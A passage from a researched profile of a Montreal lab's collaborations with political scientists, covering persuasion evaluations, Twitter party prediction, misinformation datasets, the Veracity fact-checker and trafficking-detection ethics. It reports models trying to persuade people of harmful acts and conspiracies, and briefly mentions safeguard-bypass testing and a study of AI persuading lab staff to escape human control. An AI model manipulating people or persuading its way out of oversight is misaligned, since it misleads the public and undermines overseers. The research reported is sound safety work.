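Neither of his supervisors co-wrote the original study. Its method built on work that Adam Gleave, one of its two lead authors, had published in 2020 on attacking game-playing agents. FAR.AI's existing agenda and Pelrine's skill at Go explain the study well enough without the lab's influence, even though, like the misinformation papers, it uses something simple to expose flaws in a system with an impressive score.

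### From judging claims to measuring persuasion

His work on persuasion is closer to his doctorate. A persuasion evaluation tests whether a language model will try to change someone's beliefs, or whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured only whether models try, because asking real people to sit through arguments for violence would be unethical, and a simulated person may not change its mind as a human would. A failed attempt also matters, because the same argument might work on someone else.

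Their Attempt to Persuade Eval has 100 topics in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. The tested model is told to persuade a second model, which plays a person who starts out disagreeing. A third model decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade.

Every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics. On the plainly harmful ones, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried about 30% of the time, while o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet almost always refused. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100, but it refused every time the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts. Its safeguards evidently covered helping with these acts but not encouraging someone else to commit them.

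The judge model agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases. With four other models as judges, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 56% to 65%, so the finding doesn't depend much on the choice of judge. The judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts because it couldn't reliably grade how hard a model was trying. The test openly instructs models to persuade, which Kowal and colleagues acknowledge is different from a model covertly manipulating people for its own ends.

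FAR.AI reran the test on newer models in February 2026. GPT and Claude models had improved and almost never complied with requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether such attempts work on real people. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The table gives the average change in points.

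| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds, partly because GPT-4o sometimes ended up arguing against the conspiracy when it had to stick to facts. But it could still mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context.

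Among the newer models, only GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, and people assigned to hear its case for one ended up believing it 14 points less. Claude Opus 4.6 promoted them as instructed in 97% of conversations. Together with the February results, this suggests that a model can have good safeguards against encouraging violence but poor ones against spreading false beliefs.

Corrections reversed the effect. After the first experiment's misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, then had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The same happened with standard GPT-4o. This is encouraging, but the correction came straight away, from researchers who knew which claims were false, and someone misled at home might never get one.

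People were also more careful about what they would post. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a conspiracy cut the share of participants willing to publish a post supporting it by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for a conspiracy raised that share by less than nine points even with Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. However, these were mock posts that nobody had to publish.

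### How much came from the lab?

Pelrine's biography stresses "more realistic data, more comprehensive experiments, and deeper understanding" as well as new methods. This fairly describes the 2021 and 2023 papers. It also fits the persuasion research, which replaced a doubtful measure of success with one the researchers could check, and then tested persuasion on real people. Simple baselines are harder to find in the later work. The instruction to be accurate is simple and worked better than GPT-4o's standard safeguards, but it isn't the kind of baseline used in the earlier papers.

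The most convincing link is the subject. He spent his doctorate on how people might tell true claims from false ones, and at FAR.AI he has studied how machines might make that harder. Rabbany isn't an author of either persuasion paper, though Godbout, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand worked on both. The 2026 study adapted an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, so its design owes more to them than to anyone in Montreal.

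Rabbany did take part in some of his safety research. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 14 different papers by Pelrine, and she co-wrote ten of them. Two of those ten, both from 2024, are about weaknesses in the safety of AI models. The four papers without her are all on safety or robustness. The index leaves out his 2021 and 2023 misinformation papers and both persuasion papers, so the proportions don't mean much.

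At FAR.AI he also leads tests of whether the safeguards on widely used AI models withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. This work has led to stronger protections in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is closer to the Go study than to misinformation detection, and it more likely stems from FAR.AI.

It seems likely that Pelrine, in turn, helped bring the subject of persuasion to FAR.AI from his doctorate, although nobody involved has said so in these sources. While he was still a doctoral student, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported a FAR.AI project on deception and disinformation by AI, listing him under both FAR.AI and Mila. In a second profile for Schmidt Sciences, he later named persuasion as one of his teams' main lines of work. In September 2026 FAR.AI published a study of how AI systems might use persuasion to escape human control, especially by persuading staff at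 the companies that build them.

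## Working with political scientists, and whether the model spread

Rabbany and Godbout, a political scientist, jointly supervised the doctorate of Pelrine, a computer science student. Rabbany also co-supervised master's theses by political science students at the Université de Montréal, each with a professor from the student's own department. Gabrielle Desrosiers-Brisebois, co-supervised by Godbout, and Anne Imouza, co-supervised by André Blais, both wrote theses on social media bots. Camille Thibault began a master's under Rabbany and Godbout in 2024.

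All three also co-wrote computing papers. Godbout lists 18 papers with the lab from 2022 to 2025. Thibault co-wrote five of them, Imouza four and Desrosiers-Brisebois two. Rabbany co-wrote 17 and Pelrine all 18, so the partnership between the two professors seems to have depended heavily on one student.

The papers only partly follow a division of labour in which political scientists ask the questions and interpret the answers while computer scientists supply the methods. Political science students did much of the labelling, which takes patience and knowledge of politics. But in the lab's guide to misinformation data, a computer scientist set the question. The contribution statement credits Pelrine with directing the research and with the idea for every quality test. Thibault, a political science student, led the work of finding and assembling datasets, Jacob-Junqi Tian led the experiments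 with language models, and both professors advised.

### Predicting which party people support

The question behind *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza et al., 2023) came more clearly from political science. Nine of its eleven authors had already written a paper together on polarisation during a campaign, and anyone comparing how two parties' supporters behave online first has to work out who supports which party. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues found that researchers did this in many ways, with reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. Each group had tested its method on different people, so nobody could tell which method was best.

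The choice affects the conclusions. When Pelrine and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some users, Twitter looked less polarised. Measured polarisation at the lower end of the accuracies in earlier work was roughly half that at the upper end.

They collected 5.8 million tweets from about 14,000 people who discussed the 2020 American election and whose profiles contained a word such as "conservative" or "liberal". Two political science graduate students read 2,000 profiles and decided which party each person supported. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.796. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

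κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.796 would mean that the students agreed on about 90% of profiles. A third student settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 70 people whose party nobody could determine. A language model then learned from these decisions to label the remaining profiles, with about 96% accuracy. The team used those labels to train the methods it was comparing, which had to work without access to the profiles.

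The team compared four existing methods with 34 versions of its own. One of the simplest was label propagation, which starts with users whose party is known and repeatedly passes their labels along the links between accounts, so that someone who mostly retweets Democrats is labelled a Democrat. The table shows a selection of the methods. The accuracy column covers only users with every type of data, so that each method was tested on the same people. Coverage is the share of a wider group that the method could classify, and the last column shows the number of users whose data the team could download from Twitter in 15 minutes.

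| Method | Data | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Users per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS, a language model trained on political text | Tweets | 97.8 | 100 | 343 |
| RoBERTa-large, a general language model | Tweets | 97.6 | 100 | 343 |
| Label propagation | Retweets | 97.2 | 91.2 | 343 |
| Barberá's method | Accounts followed | 96.4 | 92.7 | 14.5 |
| Label propagation | Likes | 95.7 | 93.1 | 3.4 |
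| Preoţiuc-Pietro's method | Political words | 92.4 | 100 | 343 |

The top three are too close to rank with any confidence. But label propagation on retweets took about a second to run, while the language models took more than six hours, and retweets are far quicker to collect than lists of whom people follow. For a large study on a small budget, this is probably the paper's most useful result. As in the lab's work on misinformation and link prediction, a simple method did nearly as well as elaborate ones.

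The scores were high partly because the people in the test discussed politics and stated their leanings in their profiles, which made them easier to classify than most. Barberá's method had scored 78% in its original study, which put few restrictions on who was included. We can infer rather little from the 97% about accuracy for people who tweet mainly about football.

Classifying Canadian users was much harder. The team tried to sort them among five parties in the 2021 election, without data on whom they followed and with only a sample of their tweets. The best method got 76.5% right. Merging the Greens, New Democrats and Liberals into one group, and the Conservatives and People's Party into another, raised label propagation's accuracy from 76.0% to 87.2%. The merged groups are useful for studying left and right, but not for studying why people switch between the Liberals and the New Democrats.

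### What was wrong with the misinformation data

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024) looked across the field for the faults that Pelrine and his co-authors had found in a few datasets. They collected 75 datasets and examined the quality of 45, of which 36 contained short claims and nine longer passages. The paper was a runner-up for best paper in its track at KDD in 2025.

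They first checked whether a classifier could predict the labels from the 40 most common words in a dataset. It did suspiciously well on six of the claim datasets and six of the nine with longer passages. In TruthSeeker2023, for example, nearly every tweet that mentioned a politician other than Trump was labelled false, so a detector trained on it might learn to label any tweet that mentions a politician as false. They also repeated Pelrine's earlier test with dates and confirmed that Twitter15 and Twitter16 had severe problems.

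The most widespread fault was that many claims were impossible to judge. Eight people labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets as checkable from the text alone, checkable with a web search, or not checkable at all. Without a search, at least half were uncheckable. Even with one, most datasets failed the guide's fairly generous standard, which allowed a quarter of the claims to be uncheckable. The lab's own dataset, LIAR-New, also failed, although its creators had knowingly included such claims and marked them.

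Thibault and colleagues also examined answers that were scored as wrong. One system responded to the claim "Vietnam is a place" by objecting that Vietnam is a country, which was counted as an error. Two annotators read the system's explanations for 100 supposed errors on LIAR-New and agreed that 55 were valid and 30 invalid. Of 100 supposedly correct answers, they agreed that only one had an invalid explanation. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a reasonable lower limit on how well these systems perform.

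That conclusion now looks less secure. The later study of ambiguous claims, which Mila lists among Rabbany's publications, found that most correct verdicts on several benchmarks rested on unsound reasoning. It tested a different system and may have applied a stricter standard, but it suggests that accuracy scores can overstate a system's ability as well as understate it. Either way, the guide's most practical advice still holds. Before publishing a score, researchers should read at least 25 examples that the system got right and 25 that it got wrong.

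Xiao and Mayer (2023), at Princeton, independently reached similar conclusions in *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on misinformation detection. They found that the tests often didn't represent real conditions and weren't properly separate from the training data. Their review came after Pelrine's 2021 paper but before the larger guide.

### Veracity and the Canadian Senate

Veracity, an open-source fact-checking tool, is the partnership's main product for the public. The paper *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025) lists Godbout, Rabbany and Pelrine as equal advisers.

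A user types a claim into Veracity. The language model uses what it learned in training, then searches the web if it determines that a search is needed. It gives more weight to sources with better credibility ratings, so a news agency counts for more than an obscure website. It then produces a score from 0% (unreliable) to 100% (reliable), an explanation and a list of its sources. If the score is above 60%, Veracity recommends the claim as suitable for sharing.

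The credibility ratings come from a 2023 study by Hause Lin and co-authors, including Pennycook and Rand, who later worked with Pelrine on persuasion. However, the language model generates the final score, and no published formula connects that score to the ratings. A score of 70% therefore shouldn't be read as a 70% chance that the claim is true.

Curtis and colleagues describe the tool without testing its accuracy. The guide reports tests of a similar system that used GPT-4, which give a rough idea of what to expect. Adding web search raised the F1 score on LIAR-New from 63.6% to 69.7% but lowered it on the older LIAR dataset from 50.7% to 44.8%. Finding sources doesn't always help, especially when a claim is too vague to make clear what to search for.

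In May 2026 the Canadian Senate added Veracity to the resources it offers senators and their staff, according to *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), an article by IVADO, the Montreal AI research consortium to which Godbout belongs. *Veracity, une IA transparente pour vérifier l'information* (Charest, 2026) reports that the decision followed a talk Godbout gave in April to the Canadian Study of Parliament Group, and that the office of the Senate's law clerk chose the tool. This is a modest form of adoption by an institution outside the university, since nobody is required to use the tool and neither article reports how many senators do.

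Godbout acknowledges the tool's weaknesses. Its source ratings are fixed, so a site keeps its old rating even if it gets better or worse. The team wants ratings that change with what sites publish and how they link to each other, which is close to what CrediBench attempts. The tool also depends on Llama 3.3, a Meta language model that the team can instruct but doesn't control.

French coverage is a more immediate problem for a tool serving a bilingual parliament. In one French demonstration, Veracity rated Wikipedia the most credible source, which Godbout thought a poor choice for that kind of claim. The same test in English found sources that the French version had missed, which he attributes to fewer sources being available in French. Veracity can also score the same claim slightly differently on different occasions, and it does poorly when a claim depends on a date that the user hasn't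 supplied.

Veracity's wording is cautious as a result. It might describe a claim as probably inaccurate, or the available sources as unreliable, rather than call the claim completely false. Godbout wants people to check for themselves. This fits the lab's earlier work on when a model should decline to judge, but someone in a hurry may still read a percentage and a recommendation about sharing as a verdict.

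### Asking whether to build at all

Pratheeksha Nair worked with criminologists, lawyers, ethicists and survivors of trafficking in her research on human trafficking. She worked with these outside experts differently, and they changed the project much more.

Nair came to McGill from the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, where she wrote her master's thesis on computer-generated drugs. Her CV dates the start of her doctorate to 2019, a year earlier than Rabbany's list. She wrote her first McGill papers with Yue Li, on health records and news about COVID-19, so she may have started at McGill before joining the lab.

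Her early trafficking research was meant to help investigators find suspicious escort advertisements. TrafficVis, a tool from 2022, displayed groups of connected advertisements. The experts who helped design it estimated that it made labelling a median of 36 times faster, according to the paper's abstract on Mila's site.

*T-NET* (2024), by Nair, Liu and colleagues, calls monitoring escort websites "the key to combating human trafficking" and tries to detect trafficking automatically. The system groups advertisements with similar text, then links groups that share a phone number, email address or social media account. Since confirming a single case can take years, the team wrote rules that supply rough labels, drawing on discussions with criminologists, other experts and survivors. One rule marks a group as possible trafficking if it advertises four or more people. On the real data of 10,199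 advertisements, the rules were right only 53% of the time, and each labelled about 11% of the advertisements on average. A graph neural network trained on these labels still beat the existing methods by 7% on average.

A year later Nair had largely rejected that view. Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Reframing AI-for-Good* (2025), propose "radical questioning", a process for deciding whether an AI system should exist before anyone designs it. It has five steps:

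1. Define the problem, and ask who chose that definition and who benefits from it.
2. Identify the people whom the system would affect, including those with little power.
3. Learn where they disagree, for instance about what exploitation or justice means.
4. Work out the ethical risks, including who would answer for mistakes.
5. Keep asking for criticism, and be willing to stop.

These questions undermined several assumptions behind trafficking detection. T-NET was built on the assumption that traffickers write the advertisements, but some sex workers write their own or negotiate the wording. Software that treats certain words as suspicious could lead them to censor themselves and lose income. If it flags poor English or words about ethnicity, it could direct police attention towards migrants. A false alarm could do harm even without an arrest, by exposing someone who didn't want to be found.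 A correct one might also be unwelcome, since some survivors fear the police or don't want to press charges. The paper includes T-NET among the systems that raise these problems, which is unusually frank self-criticism.

Nair and her co-authors have good reasons to doubt that automated detection would safely reach victims who can't ask for help. But the strongest argument against their alternative, a tool that relies on survivors coming forward, is that it may never find those victims either.

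That alternative is Infrared, which Nair now works on as a research associate at Mila. A survivor who has gone to a support organisation gives details such as old phone numbers and dates. The system searches archived advertisements for matches, and the survivor confirms which ones are theirs. The results can support a court case, an immigration application or a claim for debt relief. In *Infrared*, its application to the MIT Solve competition, the team says it met survivors every two weeks for six months and that they influenced the choice of indicators, the search function and the use of weak labels.

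Radical questioning therefore led the team to build a different tool, which is easier than deciding to build nothing. Infrared still depends on collecting advertisements in bulk, presumably including many by people who were never trafficked. *Ask before you Build* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, recommends making abandonment of a project a formal option, and notes that the process can become a performance if a team isn't willing to change its plans. The change from detection to Infrared is decent evidence that this team was willing to change its own.

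### Three meanings of "spread"

Whether the lab's way of working spread depends on whether "spread" means that alumni took it to new employers, that institutions adopted what the lab produced, or that unrelated groups copied the lab's approach.

Pelrine is the best example of an alumnus who kept working with political scientists after leaving the lab. His two persuasion studies again involved Godbout and other social scientists, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI joined them on the first. Neither involved Rabbany, so the collaboration no longer depended on her. But Godbout had supervised Pelrine for years, so these papers show that the two kept working together after Pelrine changed employers. Only the addition of new social scientists suggests a wider habit. Nothing in the Go study suggests that FAR.AI as a whole took up the practice.

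There is less evidence that the model spread to Oxford. Huang still works with Godbout on CrediBench, but that project and its partners are based in Montreal. *Hydra*, Rabbany's recent paper with Bronstein, is about methods for predicting how networks change and has no obvious connection with politics. Imouza brought experience in computing research to a political science doctorate, though at Rabbany's own university, and Nair stayed at Mila.

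The Senate has adopted Veracity, one product of this work. According to Mila's *Infrared* page, Infrared is ready to use and a victim services organisation has tested it with invented data, but Mila is still looking for an organisation to take it over. Even the Senate's decision spreads the tool more than the method behind it, because a senator can use Veracity without knowing that a political scientist helped to design it.

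No evidence has turned up that an unrelated group copied the lab. Good evidence would be a group that credited the lab as its model, or that began joint supervision after working with it. Similarity alone wouldn't be enough. For instance, *Trafficking Risks* describes how MZES, a social science centre at the University of Mannheim, is developing AI to help prevent child trafficking. Mila listed a collaborator from Mannheim in 2025, but nothing connects that person with the project. The project is also meant to help the police identify trafficking patterns, roughly the approach Nair turned away from.

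Similar groups would probably exist without the lab, because computational social science is older than the lab. Researchers were predicting Twitter users' politics by 2011, and Barberá published his method in *Political Analysis*, a political science journal, in 2015. *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), which tried to forecast that year's British election from tweets, reviewed earlier attempts going back to the German election of 2009. The lab also had local support from the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship, where Rabbany is on the faculty. The Centre helped fund both the party prediction study and the data guide. Joint supervision gave her political science students a more formal place in computing research than co-authorship alone would have, but the field was already established when she offered it.
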